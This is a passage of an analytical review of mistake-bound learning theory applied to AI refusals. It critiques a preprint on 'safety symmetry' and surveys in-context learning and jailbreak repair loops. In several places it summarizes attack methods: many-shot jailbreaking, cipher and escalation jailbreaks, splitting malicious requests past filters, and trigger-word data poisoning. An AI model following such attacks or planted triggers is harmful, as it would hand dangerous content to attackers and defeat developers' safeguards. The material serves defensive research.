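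Manurangsi's proof turns the search for a hidden block in a network into a question about refusal tables. The network links requests to rules. The proof builds a table in which each rule answers every request it isn't linked to, and a coin flip decides whether it answers or refuses each request it is linked to. Suppose the network contains a block of t requests that are all linked to the same 2^t rules. The table's entries for that block are random, and with high probability its rules label some set of at least t/2 of the requests in every possible way, so the Littlestone dimension is at least t/2.

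If the network has no such block, even with a much smaller number s in place of t, a simple learner can answer every request while at least 2^s rules remain. After each mistake, all the remaining rules refuse the request, so they are linked to it. After s such mistakes, fewer than 2^s rules remain, because otherwise they would form a block with those s requests. The learner then switches to halving and makes fewer than s further mistakes, so the dimension is below 2s. A program that could estimate the dimension well enough would therefore show whether the network contains a large block, and under the assumptions in the table no fast program can do that.

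### What the hardness covers

An argument about alignment takes these theorems as a premise, but they still allow a learner to have a mistake bound that is easy to compute. Halving never makes more than log2 N mistakes, and it runs in polynomial time when the class is written as a table. This bound is always available, but it is hard to find how far below log2 N the best bound lies.

Matching the best bound exactly is also hard. Manurangsi reports that Frances and Litman proved that an efficient learner with the exactly optimal bound exists if and only if an efficient algorithm computes the dimension exactly. This is stronger than the discussion in Manurangsi and Rubinstein, which had left room for an efficient learner that achieves the optimal bound without being able to compute it. The equivalence does not extend to approximations, and whether an efficient learner can always stay within,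 say, twice the optimal number of mistakes was still open in Manurangsi's paper.

The adversary's problem is also hard. Manurangsi and Rubinstein observe that if the adversary could efficiently pick the worst request at every step, a program could consult it repeatedly to build the whole mistake tree, which has at most as many leaves as there are rules, and so find the dimension. They suggest that this may be a reason to consider the mistake-bound model too pessimistic, since it assumes an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, an attacker doesn't need the worst possible sequence to cause harm, since one bad answer may be enough.

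The mistake bound is worse for a learner that can't inspect the class. Attias and colleagues consider learners that can only call a routine that takes labelled examples and returns a rule that fits them as well as possible. For some classes of dimension d, the number of mistakes any such learner makes must grow at least as fast as 2^d, even if it can make random choices. At d = 10, this is on the order of a thousand mistakes instead of ten. Mistakes can still be bounded in this setting. *Effective Littlestone Dimension* describes a learner by Kozachinskiy and Steifer that makes at most O(256^d) mistakes using only a routine that returns some rule consistent with the examples, but that bound is far too large to be useful at d = 10.

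A class can also be too large to write down. The table for the chemistry class would need about 3.7 quadrillion entries, one for each combination of the 20 features under each of the 3^20 rules. A compact circuit that computes any entry can replace the table as the input, but the problem then becomes harder. Manurangsi and Rubinstein note that computing the dimension from such a circuit is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and that even deciding whether the dimension is zero is NP-hard.

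### Classes with an easy bound

These are all worst-case results about methods that must handle every class, so they don't show that any particular class's dimension is hard to find. For thresholds, even the recursive method is fast if it stores its results, because every set of rules that comes up is a run of consecutive thresholds, and there are only 524,800 such runs. The hard tables in Manurangsi's proof contain random entries, and a structured refusal policy may not resemble them.

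The chemistry class is also easy, despite its enormous table. A program can begin by answering everything, so its first mistake is a question it should have refused. It then refuses a question only if it meets 20 requirements, one for each feature value of that first question. After each later mistake, it drops every requirement that the new forbidden question fails to meet. It never drops a requirement that belongs to the correct rule, so it never refuses a permitted question. Each mistake after the first removes at least one of the 20 requirements, so the program makes at most 21 mistakes. For every way of labelling the 20 questions that each lack exactly one feature, some rule in the class produces that labelling, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 20 mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 20 or 21, well below the halving bound of 31.

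Littlestone's main algorithm, Winnow, handles another such class. Suppose a request can show any of 1,024 warning signs, and the correct rule is to refuse if at least one of three particular signs is present. Winnow gives every sign a weight of 1 and refuses when the weights of the signs present total more than 512. If it answers a request it should have refused, it doubles the weights of the signs present. If it refuses a permitted request, it sets the weights of the signs present to zero, which is safe because a permitted request can't show any of the three signs that require refusal.

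When k of n signs matter, this version of Winnow makes at most 2k·log2 n + 2 mistakes, or 62 in the example. The best possible bound is between 24 and 27. Winnow trades some accuracy for speed. Each prediction takes time proportional to the number of signs, while halving would have to check about 178 million rules for each one.

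## The argument that hard-to-compute mistake bounds make refusals unpredictable

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that if no efficient program can compute the Littlestone dimension of every class, users who can only write prompts may be unable to predict how a language model will respond to a dangerous request. They add that this may be good for safety, because attackers couldn't predict a model's failures either. Both work in security studies at Charles University, and they deposited the paper as a preprint in PhilSci-Archive, a repository for the philosophy of science, in July 2025. Špelda's staff page at Charles University, *Mgr. Petr Špelda, Ph.D*, listed no journal version in May 2026.

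### Responses as columns of a table

The hardness theorems concern tables of yes-or-no entries, so Spelda and Stritecky first turn a model's responses into such a table. Each row is a *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model can output. Each column is a possible response, and each entry shows whether the response contains the token. The columns are the concepts that make up the concept class. Some columns are safe responses to *restricted requests*, such as requests for harmful instructions. A safe response can be a refusal or a harmless answer. For each restricted request, one column is the safest response the model can generate.

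Suppose the safest response to the question about bleach and acidic cleaner is "Open a window and leave the room." An algorithm predicts, one token at a time, whether each candidate token belongs to this response. It makes a mistake if it accepts "vinegar" or rejects "window". The *safety mistake bound* is the largest number of such mistakes the algorithm can make on any sequence that fits the class of safe responses. The setting is realizable under the paper's assumption that safety training has made the model able to generate the safest response.

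By Littlestone's theorem, the safety mistake bound can't be lower than the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses, and his Standard Optimal Algorithm reaches that minimum. The preprint adapts the algorithm to text: each time the model generates a token, the algorithm predicts whether the token belongs to the safest response, then deletes every safe response that conflicts with the correct label. This assumes that a model learns online from revealed labels while answering a prompt, which is questionable in itself.

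The adapted algorithm also leaves out how the model picks its tokens, and the algorithm's predictions never affect the output. A mistake is therefore a wrong label for a token, and it is unclear how many wrong labels correspond to a harmful response.

### From hardness to symmetry

The preprint argues in Proposition 1 that bad responses are difficult to predict because no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the mistake bound. Running the optimal algorithm requires computing a Littlestone dimension at every token, and under the usual assumptions no polynomial-time program can do this for all classes. The preprint concludes that nobody can tell whether a response will be safe until the model has generated it and someone has inspected it.

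Proposition 2, which concerns attackers, relies on how Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved their hardness theorem. They started from Label Cover, a puzzle in which the player labels the points of a network and each link constrains the labels at its two ends. Their proof converts each Label Cover puzzle into a concept class. If some labelling satisfies all the constraints, the class has a higher Littlestone dimension than if every labelling violates most of them.

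Spelda and Stritecky interpret the labels as tokens and the constraints as the building blocks of a model's safety rules. Attackers can't efficiently recover the mistake trees from the table. Spelda and Stritecky argue that attackers therefore can't learn how the constraints combine into safe responses, and can't break the constraints predictably.

The main theorem, "safety symmetry", combines the two propositions. It covers any user, responsible or malicious, who can only write prompts and look up whether a given token occurs in a given safe response. For such a user, the number of mistakes the model makes relative to the safe response is hard to predict. The authors think this favours defenders if the developer is responsible, because ordinary users get a model that the developer has tested and repaired, while attackers can't plan which unsafe response they will get.

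### The demonstration

To illustrate the theorem, the authors chose a harmless question, what we can learn from the Littlestone dimension being hard to compute, and stipulated that it was restricted. They reasoned that an answer such as "use more resources to compute it" would be unsafe because it would waste computing power and could harm the environment. Their preferred safe response was a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's discussion: "There is no efficient learner that can commit to a concrete mistake bound."

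They then drew this sentence as a path through a tree, with a token at each point, and took the number of links as the mistake bound. This was 13 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, because their tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) split the sentence differently. They measured the length of the full answers in the same way.

| Model | Prompt | Answer | Predicted mistake bound | Length of answer |
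|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The question, with the paper's title and the relevant section number | A different sentence, which the authors judged safe | None | 54 |
| GPT-4o | The same, with the paper attached | Opens with the preferred sentence | At least 13 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same, with the paper attached | Opens with the preferred sentence | At least 14 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | The question, with a hint that reverses the preferred sentence | Agrees with the hint; the authors judged it unaligned | None | Not stated |

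Attaching the paper also steered two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In total, the preprint reports six completions from four models released between late 2024 and March 2025. None of the completions is a refusal, and no answer to this question could help anyone do serious harm. The authors claim only "indicative empirical support" and warn that neither the steering nor the misleading hint is a universal technique.

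The label "safe" is also doubtful here. The halving learner is efficient when the class is given as a table, and it commits to a concrete bound. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's sentence is false if read literally, so they presumably meant a bound that matches the optimum. The authors classed GPT-4o's last answer as unaligned, but it is literally true that one can efficiently commit to a bound without knowing the Littlestone dimension.

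### Length and dimension

The figures of 13 and 14 are Littlestone dimensions only if a response's length equals the dimension of its class. The preprint groups safe responses into classes by length and, in a remark, sets the dimension of each class equal to that length. It does not prove that they are equal, and in general the two numbers differ.

A complete mistake tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each path needs its own concept. A class of dimension 13 must therefore contain at least 8,192 safe responses, and a class of dimension 54 at least 1.8 × 10^16, or about two million for every person alive. There may be that many ways to word a safe answer, but the authors don't show that the responses would fill a complete tree. A class that contains only the preferred sentence has dimension 0, because a learner with only one possible response to choose from makes no mistakes. A class of two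 different safe responses has dimension 1, even if each response is a thousand tokens long.

Length does set an upper limit on the number of mistakes, however. Suppose no safe response contains more than 20 different tokens, and a learner rejects every candidate token unless an earlier correction has shown that it belongs. The learner errs only on tokens that do belong, and only once on each, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. The hardness theorems don't rule out finding a bound like this, which takes almost no computation, though it may be far from the best one.

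### What one completion can confirm

A mistake bound is a maximum over sequences, so a single completion can show that the bound is at least 13 only if it contains 13 mistakes. GPT-4o's answer with the paper attached opens with the preferred sentence word for word, so those words contain no mistakes when measured against that sentence. The authors still count the completion as a correct prediction of the bound.

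No completion could have refuted that prediction either. If the class of safe responses had dimension 13, every deterministic algorithm would have a mistake bound of at least 13, whatever GPT-4o wrote on one occasion. The experiment did test whether the answer would open with the preferred sentence. The prompt pointed to the right section of an accompanying paper that contained the sentence, and it required an answer starting with "There". The result shows that the models could find and copy a sentence under these conditions.

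GPT-4o's answer without the attachment is meant to illustrate unpredictability, but the authors report no attempt to predict it. To show that an outcome is hard to predict, someone has to try to predict it and fail, preferably many times and with a sensible method. The two prompts together show that a model is easier to steer when its prompt contains the text the user wants back, which most people would expect without any theory.

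### Tokens and safety

Even an exact count of token mistakes would be little help in judging safety. The sentences "Use water, not acid" and "Use acid, not water" contain the same words, so a table listing the tokens in each response would have identical entries for both, even though in a chemistry lesson one could prevent an injury and the other could cause one.

Part of the preprint's notation compares tokens by position instead, which distinguishes these sentences but doesn't measure how much a mistake changes the meaning. GPT-4o's first answer begins "There is strong evidence" and departs completely from the preferred sentence after the first two words. A count by position would give about eleven mistakes, yet the authors judged the answer safe. The hint in their last prompt, "there is an efficient learner that can commit to a concrete mistake bound", differs from the preferred sentence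 by only one word but has the opposite meaning.

A better definition could use whole responses instead of tokens and have a judge label each one as safe or unsafe. The concepts would then be rules for judging responses, much like the refusal rules in the chemistry example. The dimension of that class could also be hard to compute, but sentence length would no longer give a value for it.

### What the dimension could predict

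A developer who can't compute the dimension of the right class loses no ability to predict particular responses, because even the exact value wouldn't allow such predictions. The dimension of the 1,024 severity thresholds is 10, but a developer can't tell from this which requests a learner will get wrong, or whether it will get any wrong when no adversary picks them. The dimension is also the worst-case number of mistakes for the best possible deterministic algorithm. Nobody has shown that a language model is optimal in this sense, and for other deterministic algorithms the dimension is only a lower limit on the worst case.

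Responses can also be easy to predict when the dimension is hard to compute. If a product's safety classifier catches every forbidden request and returns a fixed refusal, the developer knows the exact response to those requests in advance. This would hold even if the class of all safe responses were one of the hard tables from Manurangsi's proof.

Proposition 1 also applies a result about classes in general to one particular class. The hardness theorems are worst-case results, so a real model's safe responses might still form a class whose mistake bound is easy to compute, as the thresholds and the chemistry rules do. The preprint contains no evidence either way. It mentions "long contexts, and many safety guardrails" as reasons why the class is large, but large classes can be simple.

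The range of possible values for the dimension can also be narrow. If the table lists a million safe responses, the halving bound puts the dimension between 1 and 19. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, finding the exact value by Manurangsi and Rubinstein's recursive method would take up to about 10^112 steps, which is infeasible, as Spelda and Stritecky would expect. But if a single wrong token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, a developer who learned that the value was 7 rather than 15 would have little reason to do anything differently.

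### Secrecy and computation

The preprint summarizes its contribution by saying that mistake bounds can become inapproximable "if the responses are not fully accessible". The hardness theorems have no such condition. Manurangsi and Rubinstein give the program the entire table, and the dimension is still hard to approximate. Someone who can't see the responses lacks information that no amount of computing power would supply. The argument for safety symmetry depends on treating secrecy and computational hardness as one obstacle, when they are separate.

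Under the conditions of the symmetry theorem, the user may look up any entry in the table of safe responses. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, 200,000 lookups reveal every token in one safe response, though not their order. An attacker who does this still can't compute the dimension of a hard class, but has read much of the content that the hardness was supposed to hide. When the authors attached the paper to their prompt, they also learned nothing about any dimension, but they could predict the answer because they knew the sentence they wanted.

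Manurangsi and Rubinstein convert Label Cover puzzles into concept classes to prove that hard classes exist. A developer's safe responses would be hard in the same way only if the developer had generated them by that conversion. Safety training doesn't generate them that way, so Label Cover doesn't provide the missing secrecy.

The order of rows in the conversion shows how far it is from a real attack. Some rows of the table encode a labelling of the network, and others select which constraints to test. If the test rows came first in the mistake tree, the adversary could fit the labelling to the test, so the proof forces the labelling rows to come first. Spelda and Stritecky describe this order as a way to prevent attackers from picking easy tests. But the adversary in the proof exists only to define the dimension, and the order of rows in a mistake tree does not limit the prompts a person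 can send to a chatbot.

A secret must also be hard to work out in typical cases, while a worst-case theorem guarantees only that some cases are hard. Manurangsi's results under the Planted Clique Hypothesis come closer to meeting this requirement, because that hypothesis is about random networks. Even in those results, the hard task is to tell a large dimension from a small one in a table that anyone can read.

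Spelda and Stritecky also apply their idea to poisoned training data. Rando and Tramèr demonstrated an attack in which malicious annotators reward harmful responses whenever a request contains a trigger word, so that the word later makes the trained model produce harmful responses. Spelda and Stritecky say symmetry fails here, because the attackers know the poisoned responses while auditors face a hard computation. They suggest this could explain why such poisoning survives further safety training. A simpler explanation for the auditors' difficulty is that the attackers know the trigger word and the auditors don't. Knowing the poisoned responses wouldn't make their Littlestone dimension easier to compute.

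### How much an attacker needs

Most attackers want one forbidden answer, or a method that produces many, and they don't need to know the dimension to get either. The preprint's introduction describes automated searches for text that makes a model comply with restricted requests, and jailbreak prompts that transfer from one model to another. An attacker who has such a prompt can often predict that it will work again.

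The misleading hint in the demonstration is also a small attack. In *Safe and Efficient In-Context Learning via Risk Control*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) describe a related weakness, in which incorrect or malicious examples in a prompt influence a model's answers. They propose limiting the damage with risk control, a family of statistical methods for keeping an average loss below a chosen level. These methods don't require computing a Littlestone dimension.

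The authors concede much of this. They write that adversaries already know some of the preferred safe responses and can build simple attacks from them. They also accept that prompt filters can fail when an attacker splits a malicious request into harmless-looking parts. They conclude, more narrowly than Proposition 2, that attacks remain possible but that it is computationally hard for them to converge on responses that precisely contradict the preferred safe ones. This offers little protection, because someone who wants a synthesis route doesn't care whether it is the exact opposite of the developer's preferred refusal.

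Their policy proposal has a similar limit. If members of the public openly choose the safe responses, attackers can read them, so democratic control of a model's behaviour seems to conflict with secrecy. The paper suggests extracting general preferences from the public responses and using them to generate a second, private set for training. That would preserve secrecy only if the private responses are hard to guess, but many refusals are a stock sentence or two.

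### What efficient attackers cannot do

The best defence of this argument comes from the same passage as the sentence it draws on. Manurangsi and Rubinstein also argue there that the adversary's task is intractable, because an efficient worst-case adversary would reveal the whole mistake tree.

This argument also applies to attackers that force fewer than the greatest possible number of mistakes. Suppose an efficient attacker always contradicts the learner and can force at least half of that number in every class. A program could build the tree of the attacker's choices and find its shortest path. The path's length would lie between half the dimension and the full dimension, so it would approximate the dimension within a factor of two. Manurangsi's theorem rules out such a program if the Planted Clique Hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, then, no efficient attacker can come close to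 forcing the most mistakes in every class, just as no efficient learner can find its best guarantee in every class.

But forcing a single mistake in this game is easy. As long as two rules remain possible, the attacker can find, in one pass through the table, a request on which they differ, submit it, and declare the opposite of the learner's prediction correct. A real attacker can't choose the correct label after seeing the model's answer, so they have to find a request the model gets wrong. How hard this is depends on how common such requests are and how much the attacker learns from each attempt, neither of which can be derived from the Littlestone dimension.

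Nobody can write down the table for a real model. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives about 10^265 sequences of 50 tokens, so a circuit would have to replace the table, which makes the dimension even harder to compute. This strengthens the case against calculating a model's best mistake bound in general, but it leaves open whether the safe responses of any particular model form a hard class, and whether their dimension would help predict what the model does.

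### The case for testing

The argument shows only that a developer shouldn't expect to predict refusals by running a general program that computes the best mistake bound for any class. Special classes may still allow a useful bound.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that the hardness of computing mistake bounds strongly justifies empirical testing. They connect it to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's defence of induction, which relies on algorithms that learn from the errors of the available methods and, over time, do about as well as the best of them. If users can't calculate in advance how a model will behave, they argue, the only sound option is to use the best available method to learn from interacting with it.

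The case for testing is reasonable, but testing works only if failures are predictable enough that their rates stay similar on similar requests, even if nobody can foresee each response. Otherwise, past test results would be no guide to later behaviour. In the measurements by Aziz and colleagues, for example, a harmful prompt's language and its distance from the classifier's threshold both helped to predict failures, and finding these patterns didn't require computing a Littlestone dimension.

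## Which part of a deployed system is the learner

A mistake bound applies to something that changes after its errors. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once the developer releases it, so if the model gives someone a synthesis route on Monday, the same weights will handle that request on Tuesday. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless argues that the online setting suits language models, because developers don't train them once on a fixed set of independent examples and then use them in isolation.

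Whether that is right depends on what does the learning. Spelda and Stritecky treat the model as learning while it writes an answer, but nobody reveals correct labels at that point. More plausible candidates for the learner are the training process, the model's adjustment to its prompt, and the developer who repairs the product after failures.

### Training

In safety training, the developer supplies the labels through annotators, a written policy or another model. The policy normally stays fixed during a training run, and errors are visible because the training program computes a loss for every example.

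Counting these errors is of little use, however. The program processes examples in batches, may reuse them many times, and learns from data the developer chooses. An error during training harms nobody, so the behaviour that matters is the finished model's. Unlike mistake bounds, PAC-type guarantees address that behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) similarly calls a fully online setup atypical for language models, because it presumes no prior training.

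The feedback also differs from Littlestone's. Training data often pair a prompt with just one of many acceptable responses, so they don't show whether a different response from the learner is a mistake. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), drawing on work by Joshi and colleagues, describes a learner that gets one correct response per request and no feedback on its own response. It still makes at most log2 N mistakes, where N is the number of candidate rules for judging responses.

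A variant of the halving algorithm achieves this. The learner gives each of the N judging rules a weight of 1 and outputs the response whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight. After seeing the correct response, it deletes every rule that rejects that response and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's response. The deleted weight is at least as large as the added weight, because the rules accepting the learner's response had at least as much total weight as those accepting the correct one. The total starts at N and therefore never exceeds it. The correct rule's weight doubles with every mistake, so the learner makes at most log2 N mistakes, or 19 for a million rules.

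This assumes that one of the rules accepts every demonstrated response. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also covers the case where no rule does. In its examples of that case, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, grows roughly with its square root, or stays constant, depending on what the learner finds out after each answer.

Developers also train transformers, the type of network behind language models, with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the loss, rather than with an algorithm like this one. If a rule is a majority vote among some subset of d features, there are at most 2^d rules, so halving makes at most d mistakes. Yet *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that the transformers it analyses can keep a large error on majority rules after polynomially many gradient steps,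 even with exponentially many training examples. A good mistake bound for a class of rules therefore doesn't carry over to a network trained on that class by gradient descent.

### Learning from the prompt

*In-context learning* is a change in a model's answers caused by text in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. For example, an app developer might put thirty labelled requests in the system prompt, and the model may then label the next request in the same way.

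*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives a PAC definition of learning from examples in a prompt. A *task* is a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. The prompt contains k labelled examples, drawn independently from one task, and a new input, and the model outputs the label it rates the most likely continuation. A set of tasks is in-context learnable if enough pretraining text and enough examples in the prompt bring the error rate to within ε of the lowest achievable rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. A single frozen model must meet this bound for every task in the set.

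Their theorem treats the pretraining text as a mixture, in which each passage comes from one task but nothing identifies which. It assumes that:

- the model's probability for each next token is close to the true one, whatever text came before;
- two passages separated by a line break are nearly independent within a task, up to a constant factor c1;
- within each task, every token has a probability above some positive number c2 in every context;
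- every task makes up at least some minimum share c3 of the mixture.

The tasks must also differ enough from each other, and the correct label must be more probable than its rivals by a sufficient margin.

Under these conditions, each example in the prompt is evidence about which task the prompt comes from. If a typical example is ten times as probable under the correct task as under a rival, three examples favour the correct task by a thousand to one. The number of examples needed is therefore polynomial in log(1/ε), log(1/δ), log(1/(c1·c2·c3)), the length of an example, and the inverse of the distance between tasks. The paper's definition of efficiency requires the amount of pretraining text to grow similarly slowly, but under the paper's own assumption that amount is only guaranteed to be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, so the efficiency claim is safest when read as applying to the prompt.

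In this theory, the model recognises a task from pretraining rather than learning a new one. The guarantee holds even when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because the inputs alone can reveal the task.

Suppose two refusal policies cover the same questions and differ only in a one-token label, "refuse" or "answer". Since every token has a probability above c2, a single example can favour the correct policy by a factor of at most 1/c2. The theorem requires tasks to be further apart than that on average, so it can't guarantee that a model will learn a refusal policy from labelled requests. Wies and colleagues expect the labels to matter when they are the main difference between tasks, but tasks that differ only in their labels fall outside the theorem's conditions. They also acknowledge that real pretraining data are noisier than their mixture.

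### Experiments with rules in the prompt

Transformers can learn some rules that were not in their training data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch on prompts built from random linear functions of 20 numbers. On new functions, its average normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its training included 32 million functions, but even the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2, so it can't have relied on memory alone.

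Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, did the same with yes-or-no rules. One class, conjunctions, requires certain features to be present and others absent, as the chemistry rules do. Another is parities, where the answer is yes when an odd number of certain features are present. The last column below gives mistake bounds for simple online learners, elimination for conjunctions and halving for parities.

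| Class of rules | Examples in the prompt | Trained transformer's error on the next input | Most mistakes by a simple online learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of 28 features | 69 | 0.0% | 29 |
| Parities of 2 out of 10 features | 139 | 46.3% | 5 |
| Parities of 3 out of 20 features | 139 | 50.9% | 10 |
| Parities of any subset of 20 features | 139 | 49.4% | 20 |

The classes with the smaller mistake bounds were the ones the transformer failed to learn. Halving makes at most five mistakes on the two-feature parities, while the transformer did little better than chance after 139 examples. A developer therefore can't infer from a low Littlestone dimension that a model will learn a rule from its prompt, although no sensible refusal policy is a parity and the transformer did very well on conjunctions. The transformer did learn parities of a few features perfectly when the prompts in training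 and testing began with examples that were together enough to identify the rule.

These transformers had been trained only on such problems. Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B without further training. With up to seven features, all three did at least as well as a method that copies the label of the most similar example. With 15 features, GPT-4 was only slightly better than that method. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that, in a test with 50 prompts, GPT-4 followed the simpler of two rules when the examples fitted both. If that holds for refusals, a model that sees no examples of a policy's exceptions may learn the policy without the exceptions.

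All of these tests measure the error on random inputs after a certain number of examples, which is closer to the PAC model than to a mistake bound. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the learner round by round. In each round, four advisers of differing reliability make yes-or-no predictions, the model makes its own, and then the correct answer appears. The model's regret is measured against the best adviser.

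DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, had about the same regret as a simple majority vote when it saw only the history of the game. Its regret fell significantly when it could write itself a short note after each round. The notes tracked how often each adviser had been right. The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer that carries a vector of numbers from one round to the next. Over 1,000 rounds, its regret was −21.1, compared with 4.9 for a standard algorithm that gives more weight to successful advisers. (Regret can be negative because a combination of advisers can beat the best one.) An otherwise identical transformer that could carry only one vocabulary token between rounds had a regret of 146.1.

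Anand and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer's weights can be set so that, in an idealised limit, it reproduces the weighted majority algorithm for any number of rounds. The algorithm's mistake bound would hold for that network, but the proof doesn't show that a chatbot has such weights. The advisers in the experiment erred at random, so the low regret is little evidence that regret would stay low if an adversary chose their errors.

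Memory is another limit. According to *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026), a learner that sees only the last L rounds can't guarantee average regret below the order of 1/√L against an adversary, so its total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Few guarantees exist for the models people use. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which covers tasks where the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose, found few papers with strong regret guarantees, particularly for adversarial or changing conditions. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on such tasks stayed competitive on unfamiliar versions over 300 steps, but those that had learned from payoffs varied more in their worst cases.

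In a chatbot, the labels in a prompt come from whoever writes it, and the correct rule can differ from one prompt to the next. The model sees an error only if someone points it out in the conversation, and without a separate memory, the correction is lost when the conversation ends. The person who supplies the labels may also be an attacker. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a prompt with examples of the model complying with harmful requests. If the model continues the pattern, it has successfully learned the attacker's rule in context.

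### The developer's repairs

After release, a developer can find a failure, retrain the model or its safety classifier, and deploy the new version. The learner is then the staff, monitoring and training programs together.

Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a repair needs. They used six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation over several turns, and many-shot jailbreaking, and gave the defender a few successful attacks of each kind. A language model then wrote 1,000 attacks per strategy that imitated the observed ones but had different harmful aims. In the most effective of five methods, they used these generated attacks to retrain a classifier that screens prompts, and set its threshold to keep the overall refusal rate steady.

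One observed attack per strategy was enough to cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three guarded models. For variants, such as Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher, the factor was more than 15. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. The average success rate over both groups of attacks was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full set.

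However, the conditions were favourable. A judge model supplied the labels, the definition of harm stayed fixed, and the researchers assumed that someone would detect successful jailbreaks afterwards. They also chose the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the repaired classifier to design an attack against it.

Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself on prompts unlike those it trained on. The classifier needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence rate against a new wave of attacks, compared with four for LlamaGuard, an existing classifier. Their slowest cases took 38 and 44 steps. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) gathers new attacks from public datasets and research papers at regular intervals, such as weekly or monthly, so it learns from other systems' failures without needing to observe its own.

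In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a repair loop in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of them work. Staff confirm a failure and collect at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training records. The system keeps all the records that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, along with some easier ones. To make the new classifier, it trains a fresh copy of the same small pretrained language model on these records and those it kept from earlier rounds.

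A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas the company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a low-resource language, because the models that write the training data are weak in such languages. Aziz and colleagues had found that refusals are also least reliable in these languages.

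After the relevant repairs, the classifier caught 98.9% of harmful requests about gambling, up from 42.6%, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless requests that used role-play, down from 66.9%. These figures come from the company's own traffic, but the repaired classifier also did well on three published attacks that the researchers hadn't used for training.

### How far repairs resemble Littlestone's game

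The repair loop matches Littlestone's protocol better than training or in-context learning does. The system answers real requests, someone confirms the correct label after a failure, and the system changes before it faces later requests. Attackers can also choose those requests after studying the current version. A mistake bound for the loop would cap the number of failures the developer ever has to repair, and the developer's repair records could help test that bound.

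In Littlestone's protocol the learner can change after each mistake, but Sangfor's classifier keeps making the same error for at least 16 hours. If D more requests arrive during each repair, a learner guaranteed to make at most M mistakes can make up to M(D + 1). The chemistry learner from earlier makes at most 21 mistakes when corrections are immediate, but with 10,000 requests during each repair, that bound rises to about 210,000.

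The loop also misses some errors, and an error that nobody notices can recur without limit. If the developer had an independent 1% chance of noticing each error, the chemistry learner would make up to 2,100 mistakes on average, even if every repair were instant. But detection depends on the attack. Someone who obtains a synthesis route has no reason to report it, and may word the request so that monitoring misses it. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats, its detector missed two of them entirely, because false claims about territory or physical harm look like ordinary text. Sangfor's own search for new kinds of harm passes a group of unusual conversations to staff only once the group has at least 30 members. Staff have to learn of smaller groups in another way, such as from a customer's complaint.

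A repair can also undo an earlier one. The halving learner never makes the same mistake twice, because every rule left on its list agrees with all past labels. A retrained network may repeat old mistakes. Sangfor's loop allows a new version to be deployed if its score on each earlier threat has dropped by no more than five points out of 100. The score, F1, combines missed harmful requests and false alarms. In practice the losses were small. The score for requests rewritten in classical Chinese fell from 96.7 after the first repair to 96.2 after the sixth.

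Finally, the correct rule may change. Some of the new categories that Ming and colleagues mention are newly regulated content, where the old answer was correct until the regulation changed. By contrast, a disguised request for a poison was forbidden before anyone invented the disguise, so a repair brings the classifier closer to the same rule. A learner that knows about each change can start again with a full list of rules, and its mistake bound then applies again after each change. With ten changes, the chemistry learner could make up to 231 mistakes instead of 21. A learner that doesn't know about a change may already have deleted the rule that is now correct, and then it has no mistake bound.

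## Error bounds for systems that generate text

Most of the learners discussed so far output labels, such as "refuse" or "answer", while a language model outputs text. Theorists have recently proved bounds for generating text. Some apply to a game in which a program sees only examples of valid strings and must produce new ones. Others relate a language model's false statements to the errors of a yes-or-no classifier.

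### Generation in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced a game between a generator and an adversary. A *language* is an infinite set of strings, such as all acceptable sentences about chemistry. The generator has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, and the adversary secretly picks one as the target. In each round, the adversary reveals a string from the target, and the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't revealed yet. The adversary must eventually reveal every string in the target, but the generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs belong to the target. The generator succeeds if, from some round on, they all do.

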